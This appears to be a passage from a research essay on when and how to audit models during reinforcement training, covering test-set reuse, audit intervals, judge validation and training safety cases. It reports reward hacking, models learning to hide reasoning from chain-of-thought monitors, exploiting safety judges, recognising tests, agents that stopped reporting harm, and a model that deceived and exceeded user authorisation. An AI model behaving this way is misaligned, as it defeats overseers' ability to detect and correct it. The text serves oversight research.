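Outsiders also have to trust developers to describe their own monitoring correctly. Three days after publishing its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a statement about how it had tested its monitoring of reinforcement training. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring system had covered only one key component. A test of one component can't show how often hacks escape the whole system.

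An outside critique, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes a more serious error. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

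A training error that lets the reward depend on a model's written reasoning can also weaken the audit. The model may learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its reward, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less reliable. Both problems are public because Anthropic disclosed them, which is some reason to trust its reports. But outsiders can learn only about errors the developer has noticed.

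### Safety tests at successive checkpoints

Zarov and colleagues also tested ten checkpoints on three safety scenarios that were not part of training, with 30 runs per checkpoint. In one, a group of agents could take control from a human committee. In another, other agents urged the model to join a cyberattack. In the third, the model had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report.

The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from the committee or joined the attack at any checkpoint, and at least 99% refused to sign the report. (Zero cases in 30 runs still allows a true rate of up to about 10% at any one checkpoint, with 95% confidence.) An auditor who measured only refusals would have concluded that training had changed nothing. But the agents could also report the problem to a human, and this changed a great deal:

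| Scenario and measure | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 190 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report to the inspector | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |
| Falsified report: agents who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 68% | 53% |

In the first two scenarios, most of the decline had happened by step 100, when only 20% of the cyberattack runs contained a report. In the third, reporting fell by almost half and then recovered, so tests at only steps 50 and 190 would have shown no change. Results also fluctuated in a separate experiment in which agents could contribute to a common fund. Average contributions were 49% of the available money at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150, and 51% at step 200.

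The cyberattack test changed slightly during the audit. At first, a fixed version of the model from step 150 played the agents who urged the others to attack, but from step 186 onwards the checkpoint under test played them. This makes the last results less comparable with the earlier ones, but it can't explain the main decline, which happened before the change.

The agents mostly still recognised what was wrong. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in their reasoning in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, falling to 70% at step 200. A test of whether the model understood the situation would therefore have missed most of the decline in reporting. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this explanation. They also lacked the computing power for a matching run with a single agent, so they can't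 determine whether training the agents as an organisation contributed to the decline.

Testing a model just before release can also miss serious problems. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not shown signs of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour in question, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted area. It is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, but expects monitoring and reducing reward hacking to become harder as models advance.

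## Whether audits scheduled by checkpoint can replace a fixed test set

Since audit results go stale as training continues, the obvious remedy is to repeat the audit. Instead of a fixed test set, the auditor would have an *audit schedule*, a rule for when to repeat the audit during training and what each audit contains. The argument for this replacement runs as follows:

1. An audit result holds only for the policy and the cases that the auditor tested.
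2. Reinforcement training changes both.
3. A fresh audit of a checkpoint gives a valid result for that checkpoint.
4. A series of fresh audits provides everything that a fixed test set provides.
5. Auditors should therefore replace the fixed test set with fresh audits of successive checkpoints.

An audit result generally holds only for the policy and cases tested, but some results last longer. If a later policy differs very little from the tested one in every state, the auditor can apply the old result to it with a margin of error. A few results, such as Zarov and colleagues' check that trivial programs score about zero, don't depend on the policy.

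Training changes the policy and its cases, but at very uneven speeds. Yang and colleagues' model learned a shortcut within thirty steps, whereas the DQN agents with a large replay buffer still showed no shortcut long after they found the best route. The number of steps since the last audit is therefore only a rough guide to how stale the result is.

A new audit removes the errors caused by old rollouts, but it still covers only the features on the auditor's list and can miss a rare exploit. If it uses the same automatic judge as the last audit, it also repeats that judge's mistakes. Its results start to go out of date at the next training step.

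The weakest part of the argument is the claim that fresh audits provide everything a fixed test set does.

### What a fixed set still provides

Suppose removing a hint from the prompt lowers a policy's success rate by 4 percentage points at one checkpoint and by 12 at a later one. The policy may have begun to respond differently to the same situations, or it may now encounter situations where the hint matters more. A fresh audit at each checkpoint can't distinguish these explanations because the policy and the situations it encounters changed together.

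Write Δ(π, *d*) for the dependence of policy π on the hint in the states *d*. The change between checkpoints 1 and 2 then has two parts:

Δ(π₂, *d*₂) − Δ(π₁, *d*₁) = [Δ(π₂, *d*₁) − Δ(π₁, *d*₁)] + [Δ(π₂, *d*₂) − Δ(π₂, *d*₁)].

The first bracket compares the two policies in the old states, and the second compares the new policy's dependence in the old and new states. Both contain Δ(π₂, *d*₁), the new policy's dependence in the old states, which the auditor can measure only if those states were saved. If that dependence is 5 points, the changed response accounts for 1 of the 8 additional points and the changed states for 7. A repair should then start with whatever leads the policy into the new states.

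A fixed set can consist of saved states or just of prompts. Fixed prompts go stale more slowly than saved states, because the current policy generates everything after the prompt. They also make comparisons between checkpoints more precise than drawing new prompts for each audit would. As an extreme example, a policy might always solve half of all prompts and never solve the rest. Two audits of that same policy would agree exactly if they used the same prompts, but would typically differ by about 2 percentage points if each drew 1,000 new ones.

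A test set chosen before training also doesn't depend on auditors' latest guesses. Auditors tend to add tests for exploits they have just found and drop tests that repeatedly find no problems. If audits find more problems after several rounds, the tests may have improved, the policy may have become worse, or both. With a fixed test set, better tests can't explain the increase.

But a fixed set also keeps any defects it had at the start. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used public collection of brain scans for tumour detection and found that 28.8% of the official test images were nearly identical to a training image. The collection also merges several sources with different proportions of tumours. A simple model given only technical details, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, could distinguish scans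 with and without a tumour. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of tumour scans and tumour-free scans it classified correctly, was 0.959, on a par with some of the networks given the scans themselves.

Removing the duplicated test images changed the networks' balanced accuracy by only 0.009 on average. The networks couldn't see the technical details directly, so the 0.959 is an upper limit on what the mix of sources could reveal and doesn't measure what the networks used. Still, a stable score on a fixed set isn't evidence that it measures the right thing.

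### How reuse wears a test set out

Reusing even a well-constructed test set gradually makes its scores overstate performance, because each time developers use it to make a decision, they favour whatever happens to do well on its particular cases.

In a recent example, *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out household tasks in a simulator and used the same 32 tasks to choose the best checkpoint and to report its result. They did the same for every method they compared and disclose that they kept no separate development set. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 3.1% to 28.1%.

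To see how much such a choice can inflate a result, suppose that eight checkpoints would each complete 25% of such tasks safely in the long run. With 32 tasks, chance typically moves each result by about 8 percentage points, so the best of eight independent results would average about 36%. The real inflation is probably smaller because checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Selection also can't easily explain the whole gain in *SafeBranch*, since the rate rose from 5.1% to 35.5% and from 4.8% to 46.9% on two larger sets of altered tasks. But the 28.1% figure is still likely to be somewhat too high.

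The same bias affects confound audits. A developer who audits ten checkpoints for a shortcut and releases the one with the smallest measured dependence on it will, on average, report less dependence than that checkpoint actually has.

A test set can also become less reliable when developers never train on it or use it to choose checkpoints, because its results can still influence which ideas they keep. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give fewer harmful answers and tested it on 200 prompts. They kept these prompts out of training and routine validation, but had checked earlier exploratory runs on them. They therefore call the test set "development-exposed" and want independent test sets to confirm the result.

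A practical solution is to keep two kinds of fixed set. Auditors use a *working set* at every checkpoint. Its results become less reliable as a measure of absolute performance but remain useful for spotting changes. Auditors reserve several *sealed sets* for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Once they have opened a sealed set and acted on the result, it becomes a working set, so the number of sealed sets limits how many major decisions auditors can base on them.

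### When to repeat an audit

An auditor can repeat the audit after a fixed number of steps or in response to an event. Each kind of trigger has a characteristic weakness:

| Trigger | What it helps to catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of steps | Gradual changes without any other sign | An exploit can spread between two audits |
| Distance from the last audited policy | Large changes in behaviour | A small average distance can hide a large change in a rare state |
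| A jump in reward | An exploit that has begun to pay off | Dependence on a confounder can change while the reward barely moves |
| A changed environment or grader | A move from a closed exploit to another one | The policy can change without any outside change |

To measure policy distance, the auditor should use text from both the old policy and the current one, since Li and colleagues' collapsed runs looked normal on text from the old policy. The auditor should also measure the distance from the last audited policy, because the distance between consecutive steps can stay small while the total grows.

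A sudden rise in reward is a good reason to look at rollouts, but a smooth reward curve is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since policy confounding can develop after the reward has levelled off. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a more mundane failure, an error in a widely used training library's importance-sampling correction. The training loss fell normally and the policy seemed to improve, but a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

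Any change to an environment or grader should trigger an audit that covers more than the exploit that prompted the change. Beigi and colleagues' model moved to the remaining exploit within 60 steps of losing the other two. Auditing after each repair would be impractical in a run like Avalon-M1, which had about three repairs for every two steps. Developers could instead group repairs into batches and audit after each batch.

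Developers may also use capability to trigger audits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The threshold would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Much of what reinforcement training adds comes from such reasoning, so perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for these audits.

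The safest rule is to audit as soon as any trigger occurs. Event triggers should only bring the next audit forward. A small policy distance or a steady reward should not postpone it, because these measurements are known to miss some changes.

### What each audit should contain

The previous experiments suggest four components, which answer different questions:

- **Fresh rollouts** from the current checkpoint measure how often the policy shows a behaviour. The auditor should take them before any reward filter and spread them across environments.
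- **Interventions on suspected features** measure whether the policy depends on them. Examples are adding a label to half of the prompts or starting an agent near the door without the key.
- **An open search** looks for features that aren't on the list. The auditor can compare early and late rollouts, reconstruct what the highest-scoring rollouts did or let another model hunt for exploits.
- **A constant reference set** of prompts and saved states shows how the policy's responses have changed since earlier checkpoints.

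Audits need both interventions and fresh rollouts. An intervention may expose a shortcut in a state that the policy never reaches by itself. Fresh rollouts show which states the policy reaches, but if a feature appears in every successful attempt, they may not reveal whether the policy would succeed without it.

The auditor's own detectors need testing too. When Vangala and colleagues looked for duplicate images, a standard method flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates. They discovered the error only because they had included that collection as a control. The equivalent control for an exploit detector is a set of rollouts that people have confirmed to be honest. Running this control at every audit also shows whether the detector has begun to flag the policy's new style as cheating.

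### How long the interval can be

In the simple model of exploit growth, an exploit whose odds grow by a factor *g* of 1.1 per step reaches half of all rollouts 61 steps after narrowly escaping detection in an audit of 1,000 rollouts. If the next audit came 100 steps after the first, the exploit would by then appear in about 98% of rollouts, and no audit would have taken place during its rise.

Inspecting more rollouts helps less than one might expect. The table gives the lowest frequency that each audit has a 95% chance of detecting, and the number of steps that remain before an exploit at that frequency reaches half of all rollouts:

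| Rollouts inspected | Detectable frequency | *g* = 1.05 | *g* = 1.1 | *g* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 119 | 61 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 166 | 85 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 213 | 109 | 47 |

At *g* = 1.1, ten times as many rollouts buy only 24 more steps. It is usually better to spend the same effort on more frequent audits. Suppose the auditor can afford to inspect an average of 10 rollouts per training step, and an exploit is just rare enough to escape one audit:

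| Steps between audits | Rollouts per audit | Exploit's frequency at the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 50 | 500 | 41% |
| 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 7% |
| 5 | 50 | 9% |

The best interval between audits does not depend on the budget. With *b* rollouts per step and *I* steps between audits, an audit can miss an exploit whose odds of appearing in a rollout are roughly 3/(*bI*). If those odds grow by a factor of *g* per step, they reach 3*g*^*I*/(*bI*) by the next audit, which is smallest when *I* = 1/ln *g*. This gives about 20 steps for *g* = 1.05, 10 for *g* = 1.1 and 4 or 5 for *g* = 1.25.

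The calculation leaves out the fixed overhead of each audit, such as the time people need to read the results. Including it would favour longer intervals. The calculation also requires a value for *g*, which nobody knows in advance and which ranged from about 1.004 to 1.26 in the experiments on onset. A cautious auditor would use the fastest growth seen in earlier runs with similar environments. To judge whether an interval given in days is short enough, such as the one to three days between audits of Avalon-M1, an auditor must first convert it into steps.

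When a program can recognise an exploit, the interval between checks can be almost zero. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system at OpenAI that examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Such monitoring works well alongside scheduled audits, but it only observes what the policy does and doesn't carry out the interventions that would reveal why a rollout succeeded.

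### The cost of repeated tests

Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If an auditor runs a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and repeats it independently at 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With ten features on the list, there would be 200 statistical tests and about ten false alarms. This problem affects rates and correlations, which vary by chance. If a rollout shows the policy deleting the tests, and a person confirms it, no statistics are necessary.

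This variation can be large. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints twice with matching recorded settings. One trained model's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. An auditor who saw only one of these comparisons could have been wrong about the direction of the change.

The standard remedy comes from clinical trials, where researchers want to look at the results before the trial ends. *Alpha* is the probability of a false alarm that they are willing to accept. In *alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, they fix a total, such as 5%, and decide in advance how much of it each look may use. For 20 audits, the simplest plan gives each one 0.25%. If the number of audits is unknown, audit number *k* can receive

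0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first audit, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. However many audits follow, the total never exceeds 5%. Clinical trials can use more efficient plans because each look adds data about the same treatment. A policy changes between audits, so the auditor generally can't pool the data in that way.

Stricter tests detect problems later, but the delay is short if the problem grows quickly. Suppose a feature normally appears in 2% of rollouts, and each audit inspects 1,000 rollouts. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises the alarm at about 28 occurrences, and a test with a 0.25% rate raises it at about 34. If the feature's odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, its frequency rises from 2.8% to 3.4% in two steps. With a growth factor of 1.004, the same rise takes about 50 steps.

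The auditor could instead keep the sensitive test and confirm each alarm on new rollouts. If the two tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, their combined rate is 0.25%, the same as the strict test's. In 20 audits without a real problem, the auditor would need to run only about one confirmation.

*Anytime-valid tests* go further and let the auditor look at the results after every rollout. They work like a bet against the claim that all is well. To test whether a feature still appears in at most 2% of rollouts, for example, the auditor can proceed as follows:

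1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 2 for each rollout with the feature, and by 0.96/0.98 for each rollout without it.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1, so in both cases the score doesn't tend to grow. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that such a score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. If the rate rises to 4%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 400 rollouts.

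This guarantee holds even if the policy changes, as long as the rate never exceeds 2%, which makes the method attractive for reinforcement training. Its main weakness is that a long period with a low rate lowers the score. After 1,000 rollouts with a rate of 1%, the score would typically be about a millionth, and detecting a later rise would take about 2,000 rollouts. The auditor can avoid this by restarting the test at each audit and dividing the 5% among the restarts, as in alpha spending.

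### Validating a judge before and during training

Language models judge many of these audits, and the policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a staged protocol for checking such a judge, which is one of the few attempts to specify which audits to repeat after which change.

The judge in their main experiments, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability *p* that an answer is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Developers can accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. The dangerous error is then a *confident miss*, a harmful answer that the judge confidently passes as safe, because the stronger judge never sees it. The protocol has four stages:

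1. **Before training**, freeze the wording of the question and choose the confidence threshold. Lee and colleagues took the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 examples, which was 0.93.
2. **Offline**, test the judge on answers with human labels to see in which direction it errs.
3. **During training**, measure whether the policy produces more confident misses. Two other judges, which don't affect the reward, identify the harmful answers.
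4. **After training**, have people label a sample of late rollouts.

If the judge's developer releases a new version, the auditor repeats the offline tests on it, checks that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeats the training test. Switching to a different judge requires all four stages. Lee and colleagues advise against choosing a new threshold while the old one still works. For a new version of Jev, the rule would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two examples.

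In offline tests, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30. The first would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's, so a second judge is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

For the training test, Lee and colleagues distinguish the *share* of harmful answers that are confident misses from the *amount*, which is confident misses as a fraction of all answers to harmful prompts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful early on, and the judge confidently passes 15 of them. Later, 10 of 1,000 are harmful, and it passes 5. The share has risen from 15% to 50%, but the amount has fallen from 1.5% to 0.5%. Training has reduced detected harm faster than missed harm, but it has reduced both, so an auditor who reported only the share would have raised a false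 alarm.

They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 300 steps, and compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Runs | Change in the amount of confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 11 | Fell in all runs, significantly in 7 |
| Jev's verdict rounded to 0 or 1 | 2 | Rose significantly in both, by 1.5 and 1.7 points |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open classifier | 2 | Flat according to one reference judge, but a significant rise in one run according to the other |

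Rounding the same judge's output was enough to shift harmful answers toward ones the judge fails to detect. This shift would not have been visible on a standard benchmark. On HarmBench, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% for the original model to about 16.5% in the two runs with the rounded reward, which looks like a clear improvement. The increase in confident misses was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, so a pooled figure again hides a problem in a subgroup.

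The WildGuard result depends on which reference judge is used. Many of the answers opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, and one reference judge labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. But the reference judges also overestimated harm. In a human audit of 200 late rollouts from two runs with Jev, people judged only 13.3% of the suspected confident misses to be harmful. The two annotators often disagreed and never both labelled the same confident miss harmful. Even the strongest language models caught at most one of the ten confident misses whose final label was harmful.

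Retesting the new version of Jev on 4,324 examples cost $0.14, so the protocol is cheap enough to repeat. But the evidence for its criteria is limited, because Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from the same experiments. The training test also produces a result only at the end of a run, and it would miss a problem that appears after step 50 and disappears before step 150. It is therefore better suited to choosing a judge before a large run than to detecting problems during one.

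### How diagnostic imaging handles models that change

Imaging researchers have had to deal with changing hospitals and updated models, and their methods offer some guidance. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues proposed that auditors start from the clinical task, consider how the model could fail and what the consequences would be, and then test for those failures. Their tests include comparing subgroups, deliberately trying to make the model fail, and exploring its errors without a fixed list of causes. They consider developers and users jointly responsible for safety monitoring.

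The contents of such an audit need few changes for reinforcement training, since the exploratory study corresponds to an open search and the deliberate attempts correspond to interventions. The timing carries over less well, because a hospital can act on the findings while its model stays the same, but a policy in training may have changed before the findings are written up.

Hospitals can use *drift monitoring* to decide when to test a model again. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines data drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. A hospital that detects drift has reason to re-evaluate the model on current data. If performance has fallen, the hospital can retrain the model, replace it or withdraw it. The paper distinguishes drift from a single unusual image, where the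 model may still work well on all others.

The same distinction is useful for rollouts. An auditor should inspect a single strange rollout, but run a new audit when the whole distribution shifts. Monitoring inputs is enough to decide when to repeat the audit only if the model is frozen. During training, a policy can respond differently to the same prompts, so the auditor has to monitor its actions too. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that drift detection is not widely used in medical imaging, so it is an example to learn from more than a proven system.

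For updates to the model itself, the United States has *predetermined change control plans*. A law of 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
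- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each update has to meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A manufacturer that follows the plan can introduce these updates without a new application for each one. An update that fails its tests stays out of use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

Developers could write a similar plan before a training run, specifying which environments and graders they may change, which audits follow each change and which results would stop the run. Deciding this in advance would help guard against the temptation to relax a criterion after an expensive run narrowly fails it. But the plan could not describe every change to the policy. A manufacturer chooses each modification and can test it before it affects any patient, whereas nobody can list in advance what a policy will learn from its next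 thousand steps. The policy is also already acting on what it has learned in its environments before the next audit.

### Whether only the released checkpoint needs auditing

Auditing only the checkpoint that people will use would avoid much of this work, since developers discard most of the others. A released checkpoint is frozen, like an X-ray model, so the result of a thorough audit remains valid as long as the cases stay similar. This also leaves more money for human labels and avoids repeated use of the reference sets. The approach is reasonable if training can't affect anything outside a closed environment and the developer is willing to abandon a run whose final checkpoint fails the audit.

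Those conditions often don't hold for the most capable models. InfoCom mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. An audit before release comes too late to prevent harm that a policy causes during training.

Late audits also make repairs harder. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, an exploit that further training had suppressed returned much faster than it had first appeared. An early audit might have led the researchers to repair the tests before the policy learned the exploit. Late audits are also more difficult if the policy has learned to keep signs of exploits out of its reasoning or to recognise tests.

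The last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best one to release, either. Latif and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open family of language models. In the branch that learned to follow instructions, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised training on one benchmark, but was 9.8% at the end. On another benchmark, it went from 39.0% to 3.0% and then 3.9%. A developer who tests only the final model wouldn't know that a safer version existed. (Other abilities may have improved in the meantime, so the safer version isn't automatically the better choice.)

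Release tests can still stop a bad model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more often went beyond what users authorised. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement training. The cancelled model's test results can suggest what to look for in those runs, but they can't show that the new policies are free of these problems.

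### Safety cases for continuing a training run

Company policy now also addresses when to audit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea during training, before deployment. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement training run of a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term aim.

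The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several proposed measures that directly concern confounders and exploits. Both AI agents and people would review the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits past which training must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement training, not later use of the model.

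The procedure also includes safeguards against wishful thinking. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and that every senior reviewer would have a veto. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. Developers would also need a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

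That last provision is an event trigger, so it works only when somebody makes a finding, and a confound can invalidate the safety argument without producing an alert. A safety case that relies on 1,000 clean rollouts may be out of date within a few dozen training steps, so it should state how many steps it covers and which audits would extend that coverage.

Evidence from smaller runs can help, but it can't rule out an exploit that only a larger model can find. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Deng and colleagues' simulator offers some support for this approach, but only for a known loophole and two models from the same family.

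OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from there to release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. These measures reduce the harm a missed exploit can do between audits, but they don't stop training from reinforcing the exploit.
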